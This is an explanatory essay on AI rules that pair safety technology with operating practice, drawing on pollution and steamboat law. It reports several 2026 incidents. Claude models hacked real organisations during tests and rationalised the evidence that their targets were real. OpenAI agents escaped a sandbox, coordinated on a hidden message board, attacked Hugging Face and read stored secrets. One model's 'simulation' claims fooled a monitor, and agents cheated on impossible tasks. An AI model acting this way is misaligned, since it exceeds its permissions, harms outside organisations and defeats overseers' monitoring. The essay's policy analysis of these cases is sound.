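# Rules that require both safety technology and safe operating practice in AI

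## What is a standard that combines technology and practice?

A technology-plus-practice standard is a binding rule that requires a company both to use a safety technology and to have the staff, training and operating procedures that make it work. Some pollution, workplace, nuclear and transport rules take this form. The term is a descriptive label, and laws use other words. Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act lists "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standards" and includes operator training among them. European pollution law uses the phrase "best available techniques" to cover both a plant's equipment and the way the plant runs it. Whether lawmakers can write similar rules for artificial intelligence depends first on how the technology and the practice support each other.

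Suppose a company runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing files, sending messages and running commands. Together the agents take a million actions a day. Monitoring software checks every action and flags 95% of the dangerous ones. It also raises 1,000 false alarms a day, about one for every thousand harmless actions. To stop a flagged action, a person has to read the alert and block the action, and one reviewer can read 200 alerts a day.

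Suppose the company employs two reviewers. They read 400 of the 1,000 alerts, or 40%, and the other 600 actions go ahead without review. The company therefore stops 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of the dangerous actions. With the same software and five reviewers, who can read all 1,000 alerts, it stops 95%.

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers take alerts in random order, that they make no mistakes, and that dangerous actions are too rare to lengthen the queue noticeably. Real operations would differ on all three points. If software ranked alerts by suspicion, two reviewers would stop much more than 38% of dangerous actions. If reviewers mistakenly approved one in five of the dangerous actions they checked, the five-person team would stop only 76%. The arithmetic also assumes that flagged actions go ahead when nobody reads the alert. If the company instead held every flagged action until someone had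 read the alert, two reviewers would be enough to stop 95%, but the backlog would grow by 600 actions a day.

The share of dangerous actions stopped equals the share the software catches times the share of alerts people read. With two reviewers, raising the monitor's catch rate from 95% to 99% would increase the share stopped from 38% to just under 40%. Adding a third reviewer instead would increase it to 57%. Keeping two reviewers and the 95% catch rate but halving the number of false alarms would increase it to 76%. Better technology can therefore sometimes replace staff, which a rule that fixes the number of reviewers would not account for.

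### Frontier developers and the harms at issue

Lawmakers have aimed most of their rules on severe AI risks at a small group of companies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had earlier defined frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Both definitions are hard to apply before a model exists, so statutes rely on the computing power used in training instead. California's Senate Bill 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. A frontier developer that had more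 than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties.

New York and Illinois both set their computing threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower and so covers more models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The article reported that a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

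*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of them enacted, and sorts AI harms into six groups, which cover disinformation, biased decisions and psychological damage, among others. Frontier rules mainly address one group, security threats. California's act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The monitoring in the example guards against autonomous attacks and loss of control, but it would do less about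 a person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

### Four kinds of rule

A company plans, acts, and then produces results, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by stage, and most later writing on the subject uses the same classification or a similar one.

A performance standard sets a required result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. US agencies have been under a presidential order since the early 1990s to prefer such standards wherever feasible, according to *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* in The Regulatory Review. In theory, companies will then find the cheapest way to achieve the result and keep looking for better ones.

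The strictness of a technology-based standard depends on what existing technology can achieve. The term is ambiguous, because Coglianese and Lazer use it for any rule that dictates equipment or steps, while environmental lawyers often use it more loosely. The US Environmental Protection Agency bases its limits for toxic air pollutants on what the cleanest plants already achieve, and says each plant is free to choose the most cost-effective way to comply. Such a limit is a performance standard whose strictness is based on technology. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that studies regulation, treats performance and design standards as the two ends of a spectrum, with most rules somewhere in between.

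A work practice standard prescribes how people operate, maintain or supervise something, such as who must be on shift, what training they need and how often they inspect it.

A management-based rule makes the company write and follow its own safety plan. In the best-known case, from the food industry, the US Department of Agriculture in 1996 required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they could control those hazards, set a limit for each point, and say what they would do if they exceeded a limit. Coglianese and Lazer stress how much this left to the plants. The government did not choose the limits or approve plans in advance, though inspectors could later review a plan and find it deficient.

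The four kinds of rule have very different results when applied to the company with the AI agents. The last column of the table assumes that the company spends as little as the rule permits. This is unfair to careful companies, but it is the right way to test a rule.

| Kind of rule | What it might require | Dangerous actions stopped by the cheapest compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Stop at least 90% of dangerous actions | 90%, if anyone can count them |
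| Technology-based, software only | Run a monitor that catches 95% with no more than 1,000 false alarms per million actions | 38% with two reviewers, none with no reviewers |
| Work practice | Have a trained person read every alert the day it arrives | Whatever the monitor catches, which could be 10% |
| Management-based | Write, follow and update a plan for finding and stopping dangerous actions | Whatever the plan provides for |
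| Combined | Run the 95% monitor and read every alert | 95% |

AI law has so far leaned towards the management-based form. California's act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which it defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk. The definition covers both technology and organisation, but the company decides what goes into each and can later change it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, and notes that one of them, Anthropic, dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. Under the California act, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not specify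 how strict the new version must be.

Management-based rules can still work. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite lower toxic air pollution in states that required prevention plans and fewer foodborne illnesses after the meat and poultry rules. The drop in illnesses is weaker evidence for planning alone than it looks, because federal inspectors were also in the plants and had the right to read the records and take their own samples.

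### What the combined form adds

Each single rule in the table controls at most one of the two numbers that are multiplied together. A combined rule controls both, so a company cannot meet it with excellent software that nobody watches, or with attentive staff watching software that misses almost everything.

In a 2018 crash in Arizona, both the technology and the operating practice failed. The software in a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The person in the driving seat, who was there to handle such situations, was allegedly watching television on her phone, according to reports that Coglianese and Crum cite. A rule covering only the software or only the driver would have left the other failure unaddressed.

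A performance standard, such as a rule that 90% of dangerous actions must be stopped, would let the company work out the mix of software and people. This is simpler than requiring both, and it is a good approach where someone can measure the result, but that is hard with AI agents. A dangerous action that the software misses raises no alert, so the company may never learn that it happened, and no one can calculate the percentage stopped without knowing the total. Coglianese and Crum make a related point that the outputs that matter from general-purpose models are often too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. Staged tests can help, because the tester knows how many dangerous actions were planted, but they measure performance only on the planted cases. It is far easier to find out how many people are reading alerts and whether any alerts went unread yesterday.

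Coglianese and Crum would disagree with this conclusion. They think prescriptive rules suit AI badly because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to know the right actions in advance, so they want regulators to rely mainly on management-based rules. That objection applies fully to a combined standard for AI as a whole, but much less to a standard for one well-understood measure. Where a best practice is clear enough, they would let a regulator prescribe it alongside the general duty to plan. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm.

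The disagreement is about whether any AI safety measure is settled enough to prescribe. Schuett and colleagues thought in 2024 that most were not. They recommended that lawmakers start with broad principles and close supervision, build up expertise in government, and move towards specific rules over time. They state their assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong. They also warn that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The reviewer example suggests a partial remedy, which is to require that every alert be read before the action goes ahead instead of requiring five reviewers. The number five becomes obsolete as soon as a monitor raises half as many false alarms, but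 the requirement to read every alert still applies, and the company can save money by buying the better monitor.

### Best available, technology-forcing and risk-based

How strict a rule should be is a separate matter from its form, and three answers to it often get mixed up.

Under a "best available" rule, the agency first works out what current technology can do and then sets the requirement. Wagner, in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, defends this procedure partly because it obliges companies to do their best when public health is at stake. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the agency usually requires the most protective level that is technologically and economically feasible. It considers cost but need not show that the benefits exceed it. *Frequent Questions*, an archived EPA page on water pollution, explains that the best available technology may rest on process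 changes or internal controls that are not common industry practice. If one company in ten runs the 95% monitor and reads every alert, a regulator could therefore require the other nine to do the same.

A technology-forcing rule requires technology that does not yet exist. For example, a regulator might give companies three years to adopt a monitor that catches 99.9% of dangerous actions, knowing that nobody sells one and hoping the deadline will lead someone to build it.

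A risk-based rule requires a company to be safe enough, regardless of what technology is available. Suppose the agents attempt ten dangerous actions a day. A company that stops 95% of them fully meets the best available standard, but roughly 180 a year still get through. If any one of those could shut down a hospital, a risk-based regulator might keep the agents away from hospitals altogether. A risk-based rule can also be less strict than the best available standard. If the worst of the 180 is a deleted draft, two reviewers may be enough, while the best available standard would still require the company to read every alert.

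US pollution law uses these approaches in different ways. The limits in EPA's *Industrial Effluent Guidelines*, which cover factory wastewater, are based on the performance of treatment technology and are "not based on risk or impacts" on the waters that receive it. For toxic air pollutants, Congress required EPA to consider technology first and risk second. The first limits reflect what the best-controlled plants already achieve. Within eight years, according to EPA, the agency must assess the remaining health risk and decide whether the limits protect the public with "an ample margin of safety". It must also review the limits every eight years in case pollution controls have improved.

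AI proposals can blur the line between standards based on risk and standards based on best practice. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately, which is a risk-based complaint. ARI's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), calls for "minimally adequate" federal standards that reflect best practices and never drop below a level already set. Tests of adequacy and best practice give different answers whenever even the best developer's practices leave too much risk.

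## Which AI safety measures depend on people as well as technology?

At least four AI safety measures need both software or equipment and people who know how to use it. AI developers guard model files against theft, filter what users ask and what the model answers, monitor AI agents so that someone can stop them, and isolate models from the outside world during tests.

| Measure | Technology | Staff | Training | Operating method |
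|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Secured servers, access controls, blocks on outgoing traffic | A security team and a short list of people with access | Spotting insider threats, practice against hired attackers | Review and withdraw access rights, test the defences |
| Filtering misuse | Software that reads requests and answers and blocks prohibited ones | Investigators who follow up suspicious use | Knowledge of the subject, such as hacking or biology | Control who may use a model without filters |
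| Monitoring agents | Software that reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and a means of stopping it | Responders on call day and night | Recognising misbehaviour, practising shutdowns | Time limits, escalation rules, named people who can stop a run |
| Isolating models during tests | A sealed computing environment | Engineers who build and check it, often at another company | Finding leaks before the model does | Check before every test, confirm that the task is solvable |

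Training is the least developed of the measures that depend on people. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both describe new monitors and procedures, and OpenAI's also describes clearer rules on who may stop a test. Neither company announced a training requirement for the people who handle the monitors' alerts.

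### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters and monitors. The standard reference on preventing this is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. It covers 38 distinct kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 should keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 should keep out a government that has made the company a priority target, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

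RAND stresses that a developer needs a broad set of practices to avoid serious gaps, and no single product is enough to reach level 3. Some of these practices involve staffing, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights, watching for insiders who might leak them, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in.

There is little evidence of how well companies do this because they do not publish their security levels. The FAR.AI speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on Substack, estimates that they are at about level 3. If these estimates are right, the companies can keep out most criminals but not a determined government.

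The same commentary describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. This was much less serious than if the group had obtained a copy of the model's weights. But the weak point was a decision about whom to trust with access, which better encryption would not have changed.

Anthropic's account of its 2026 security work is mostly about people. In early April, the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and let each team return to its old work only after meeting strict criteria. It also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Access lists can no longer cover only employees, because AI agents now work inside AI companies.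 In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

### Filtering misuse

Anthropic's publicly released models come with classifiers, programs that check each request and answer and block prohibited material such as malicious software. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the company's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse and helps improve the defences. Anthropic calls its safeguards generally effective, but says that criminals keep looking for ways around them. Investigators can notice when many harmless-looking requests add up to an attack, which a classifier can miss because it checks each request separately.

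For the most recent figures, Anthropic ran its filters over records of three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The hacking classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and a separate filter for autonomous agents would have blocked two. Three cases are very few, and nobody in them was trying to sneak a request past the filter, as a criminal would. The exercise also didn't measure how well the investigators work.

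None of these filters was running at the time. Developers turn them off when testing hacking ability to see what the model can do at full strength, and some outside partners also receive models with reduced safeguards. The protection a filter provides therefore depends partly on who may turn it off and what replaces it. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

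### Isolating models during tests

A hacking test run with the filters off has to take place in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from everything else. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which the sandbox was not sealed. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to complete the exercise.

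Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the one outside partner that built all four tests as Irregular. Irregular's chief executive had co-written the RAND report on protecting weights, so lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the connection was open.

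The intrusions went unnoticed for months. The earliest dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and by the next day it had found three cases among 141,006 test runs. That search missed a batch of records containing the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions either.

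The seven runs involved each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in. For most tests, however, Anthropic had been running automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes none of the break-ins would have happened in a properly sealed sandbox. Better set-up would have prevented the harm but left the recklessness undiscovered.

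A sandbox can also fail when it is configured as its builders intended. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped one by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

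Poor preparation contributed even here. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Removing such tasks beforehand needs no new technology. OpenAI's figures also suggest that impossible tasks played a part. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves.

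Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. The sandbox must have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before every test. Before the first run, the model tries to escape the sandbox without an internet connection while people closely supervise it. Testers confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is out of bounds, and run a monitor that can end the exercise and alert a person.

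### Monitoring agents and stopping them

The Hugging Face incident is also the best-documented case in which monitoring software worked but the organisation's response failed. In late May, according to the timeline in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

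On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not understand at the time the significance of the message board, which a colleague's team had seen six weeks earlier. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

The response to the last alert was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

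OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that its most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Applied strictly, that rule would have stopped the tests on 19 July two hours before the agents reached the secrets. But staff might not have graded the first alert as severe, since it concerned unusual account activity.

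The new procedure makes stopping the default, whereas on 27 June the staff in effect needed a reason to stop the test. False alarms will now interrupt expensive work, and OpenAI's researchers may come to resent the interruptions.

The other gap was that OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests, although it already used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors it applied in its review. A page alone also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop a test, since they had received a warning on 27 June and let this one continue.

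In Anthropic's replays, its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own incidents. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident. The reasoning contained insistent claims that everything around the model was a simulation, and the monitor treated them as true.

### How well people oversee AI

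Monitors usually pass hard decisions to a person, and experiments show that people often get them wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes two of the main problems. Approval fatigue occurs when people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

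*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how much agent overreach gets through. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files.

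The people who set their own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (give or take about 12 points). This was because they had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, in 114 of 140 cases, and then said yes when asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

Yan's figures imply that even the group that decided on every action let through about two in five of the excessive ones. If professional reviewers did no better, the five-person team in the previous section's example would stop 57% of dangerous actions instead of 95%. Professional reviewers would probably do somewhat better, because Yan's participants had no special training and some may have been happy with the excessive actions.

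Expertise does not remove the problem, though. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants easily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault or misread the evidence they had. These results are fairly encouraging for monitoring, where an alert makes the problem visible, but discouraging for any rule that relies on a person to notice trouble unprompted.

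Anthropic found a similar weakness among its own staff. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults, including ways for a model to cheat. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use too long. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Clear criteria are necessary because people disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An inspector grading a company's reviewers on accuracy would have no agreed set of correct answers.

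### Naming someone responsible

Companies increasingly use AI agents to check work as well as do it, which raises the question of whether operating practices matter when the staff are not human. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (one manager and eight programmers) running on the same model. They did this for five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

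In one task the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the result showed which goal the agents put first. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model, than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with the two next-best models and 5 or less with the two weakest.

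The researchers then tried to close the gap. A group chat helped only partially, and only with some models. Having agents review each other's work was unreliable, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped considerably with most models. A written safety specification from the manager gave a smaller and less consistent benefit. Only the safety lead and the specification together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

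The safety lead seems to work because it makes someone responsible for the problem. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished software, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix the fault when they found it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team.

The evidence is good for this task but weaker beyond it. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview teams were only 3 points worse than a single agent, and the same three behaviours explained much less of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the four researchers. Teams of AI agents may not behave like teams of people. Still, the pattern resembles what happened at OpenAI, where one team saw the message board in May, but in July the people who could have acted on it did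 not know what it meant.

### What a rule could already require

A measure is ready for a binding rule if some companies already practise it, an inspector could tell whether a company does, and there is reason to think it helps. None of the four measures fully meets all three conditions, but parts of each do.

Isolation is the measure closest to being ready for a rule that covers both technology and practice. Anthropic requires outside partners to accept a list of its isolation practices, and there is a yes-or-no answer to whether a sandbox had an open internet connection when a test began. The four Anthropic incidents are strong evidence that skipping this check is dangerous. For every hacking test run with the filters off, a rule could reasonably require a verified seal on the sandbox, a supervised attempt to escape it, solvable tasks and a live monitor. The live monitor is necessary because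 OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed a configuration check.

For monitoring, a regulator could now require that monitors cover tests and internal use as well as products, that someone with authority to stop a run is on call at all hours, and that activity pauses by default when an alert goes unresolved. The 30-minute limit is one company's choice and no experiment supports it, so a regulator should be ready to revise it. A regulator would also be wise to require that the activity stops in time without specifying that a human must stop it, because OpenAI ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems and requiring a human would prevent that. It is too early to require catch rates for monitors or accuracy scores for reviewers, because the catch rates come mainly from companies replaying incidents they had already studied, and reviewers do not agree on the right answers.

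Whether a rule could require protection of model weights today depends on the security level. According to another RAND report, on protecting research secrets, the measures needed at the lower levels closely match good industry practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements that frontier developers' published policies share. Rules could therefore already require limits on access, insider-threat programmes and regular test break-ins. RAND has also sketched ways to enforce such standards, from a government regime for high-risk developers to an industry body that certifies its members. Levels 4 and 5 are different, since it is doubtful that any company has fully reached them.

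Misuse filters are the hardest to write a rule for. A regulator could require a developer to run filters on its public products, employ investigators, and keep a register of who uses a model without filters and what protects the public in those cases. But the regulator could not yet say how many investigators are enough or how much misuse they should catch, because the published evidence on their work is mostly companies' accounts of their own successes.

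One objection to writing these practices into rules is that Anthropic and OpenAI designed most of them within weeks of the incidents, and OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. That is a good reason to keep detailed lists of forbidden agent behaviour out of a rule, but a much weaker reason to leave out duties such as checking the sandbox and having someone on call, which would help against many kinds of failure.

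### Models that anyone can download

All of these duties assume that a company is operating the model, but some developers publish their models' weights. According to RUSI (2026), a British defence and security research institute, people can access a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, while anyone can download an open model and run, alter or inspect it.

Most of the four measures stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Protecting the weights from theft becomes pointless. Filters and monitors are separate programs that run alongside the model on the developer's computers, so a person who downloads the weights gets neither the programs nor the developer's on-call investigators and engineers. Users can install their own filters, but the people a regulator worries about most will not. Only isolation during tests still works, because the developer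 can finish testing before it publishes anything.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training remains in the weights when they are copied. This protection is weaker than it sounds, partly because users can train it away and much of a commercial model's good behaviour comes from outside the weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems in the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the standing instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT customers get, neither of which is in the weights.

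A rule requiring both safety technology and safe operating practice for open models would therefore have to apply either to someone other than the developer, such as a cloud company that hosts the model for customers, or to the decision to publish. A rule for hosts would not cover people who run a model on their own machines. A rule on publication would have to be right the first time, because a developer cannot recall copies that others already have.

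## Which laws outside AI require both, and what limits have courts set?

Laws have required safety equipment and competent operators together since at least 1852, when the US Congress set rules for steamboat boilers and made the engineers who ran them obtain licences. Pollution, nuclear and chemical safety laws now do the same. These laws differ in whether a regulator can prescribe staffing, training or operating methods on top of a limit on the harm itself, or only where no such limit would work, and that difference has decided court cases.

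### Toxic air pollution

Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, EPA must require the greatest reduction in toxic emissions that it finds achievable. Subsection (d)(2) lists the measures EPA may rely on, which include changing a plant's process or materials, enclosing its equipment, and capturing pollutants before they escape. The list also includes work practices, operating rules, operator training or certification, and "a combination of the above".

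Subsection (h) lets EPA prescribe a design, equipment, a work practice, an operating method or some combination of these only when a numerical limit is not feasible. Whenever EPA prescribes a design or equipment, such as a filter, it must also include requirements that ensure proper operation and maintenance. A plant may use another method if it proves that the method cuts emissions at least as much. Once a numerical limit becomes feasible, EPA must write the standard as a number.

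Section 302(k) of the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. § 7602, *Definitions*) defines an emission standard as a continuous limit on the quantity, rate or concentration of a pollutant, including any operating or maintenance requirement that keeps the reduction continuous. EPA can therefore add maintenance duties to a numerical limit without first showing that the limit is infeasible.

In 1990 Congress added work practice standards to the same definition. It had reason to name them explicitly, because the Supreme Court had held in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978) that EPA's power under the Act to issue emission standards did not cover instructions on how to demolish a building. In the 1970s EPA had ordered demolition companies to wet and remove asbestos before wrecking a building. The government prosecuted a company for failing to do so, and the Court sided with the company. Congress gave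 EPA the power to set such rules in amendments of 1977 and 1978.

### Incinerators

By contrast, section 129 of the same act, the U.S. Code's *Solid waste combustion* provision, requires both numerical limits and operator training. EPA must set limits for pollutants including lead, mercury and dioxins, and must make each plant monitor its emissions and the running of its pollution controls. Three years after EPA issues the standards for a category of incinerator, it becomes unlawful to run an incinerator in that category unless every person with control over processes that affect emissions has completed a training programme that meets EPA's requirements. EPA does not have to show that the numerical limits are inadequate before requiring the training.

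EPA's rules under this section look much like the combined standard in the first section's table. For small municipal incinerators, the Code of Federal Regulations puts operator training, certification and operating requirements in the same rule as emission limits, monitoring and record-keeping. *Who must complete the operator training course* lists chief facility operators, shift supervisors and control room operators. Once the rule is in force and the plant is running normally, a new employee must finish the course before taking on duties that affect the plant's operation. Another incinerator rule in the Code requires each plant to keep a site-specific operating manual and update it every year.

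In Section 129, Congress also told EPA to develop a model training programme for operators of incinerators and large fossil-fuel plants. But it banned untrained staff only at incinerators, so only incinerator operators have a binding duty to be trained. After EPA published a draft in 1993, some commenters thought that power-plant staff would have to take the course as well. EPA replied that its rules did not require them to.

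### Pollution law in Europe

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, formally *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), covers large factories, power plants, waste plants and, since 2024, more livestock farms. Article 3(10) defines the best available techniques as the most effective and advanced ones that are practical for an industry, including its "methods of operation". Techniques include both the technology and how the operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes the installation.

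The documents that regulators use are similarly broad. For each industry, the EU adopts "BAT conclusions", which set out the best available techniques and the emission levels associated with them. Under Article 3(12), these also describe the content of an environmental management system (the company's own arrangements for controlling pollution). Inspectors check whether that management is adequate, as well as the techniques in use.

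However, Article 15 requires authorities to base emission limits on the best available techniques without prescribing any particular technique or technology. Good operating practice therefore affects how strict the limit is, but the company can usually choose how to meet it. An AI regulator that adopted only the European definition would have a broad view of what counts as best, but not necessarily the power to make a company keep someone on call at night.

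Copying Article 2's exemption for research, development and the testing of new products and processes into AI rules would be a serious mistake, because the attack on Hugging Face and the four break-ins by Claude models all happened during tests. The exemption makes sense for emissions because a laboratory emits very little compared with a refinery.

The OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty that protects the north-east Atlantic from pollution, has separate requirements for technology and practice. Member countries must require "best available techniques", which include the way a plant is run, for point sources such as factory pipes. They must also require "best environmental practice", which the treaty defines as the most appropriate combination of environmental control measures and strategies, for both point sources and diffuse ones such as farm run-off. Farm fields can't be fitted with filters,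 so the treaty relies there on codes of good practice, product labels, restrictions on use and similar measures. Downloadable AI models raise a comparable difficulty because no single operator controls them.

### Steamboats

Early steamboat law shows what happens when either safety technology or safe operating practice is missing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, traces that law through three acts of Congress over 33 years.

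In April 1838 the four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. In response, Congress required inspections that July, but it did not define a safe boiler or state how many lifeboats were "suitable". Local judges appointed the inspectors, and some chose people with doubtful credentials because a financial interest in building steamboats disqualified many of the people who understood them. In 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which had probably passed inspection, burned on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats aboard, and at least 70 people died.

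Congress passed a much more specific act 33 days later. The 1852 act listed the permitted boiler materials, required a water-pressure test of each boiler, and specified how inspectors should check safety valves. It also required pilots and engineers, for the first time, to prove their competence and hold a licence. The act therefore covered equipment and qualifications, but it regulated operating methods much less. It prohibited licensed crews from tampering with the safety devices or exceeding the pressure limit, but did not ban racing, a notorious cause of accidents.

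Enforcement remained local, and it failed badly in 1865. The steamboat *Sultana* left Vicksburg with a poorly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers released from prison camps. The boiler exploded near Memphis, probably killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service with power to make safety rules, license officers, investigate accidents and limit passenger numbers.

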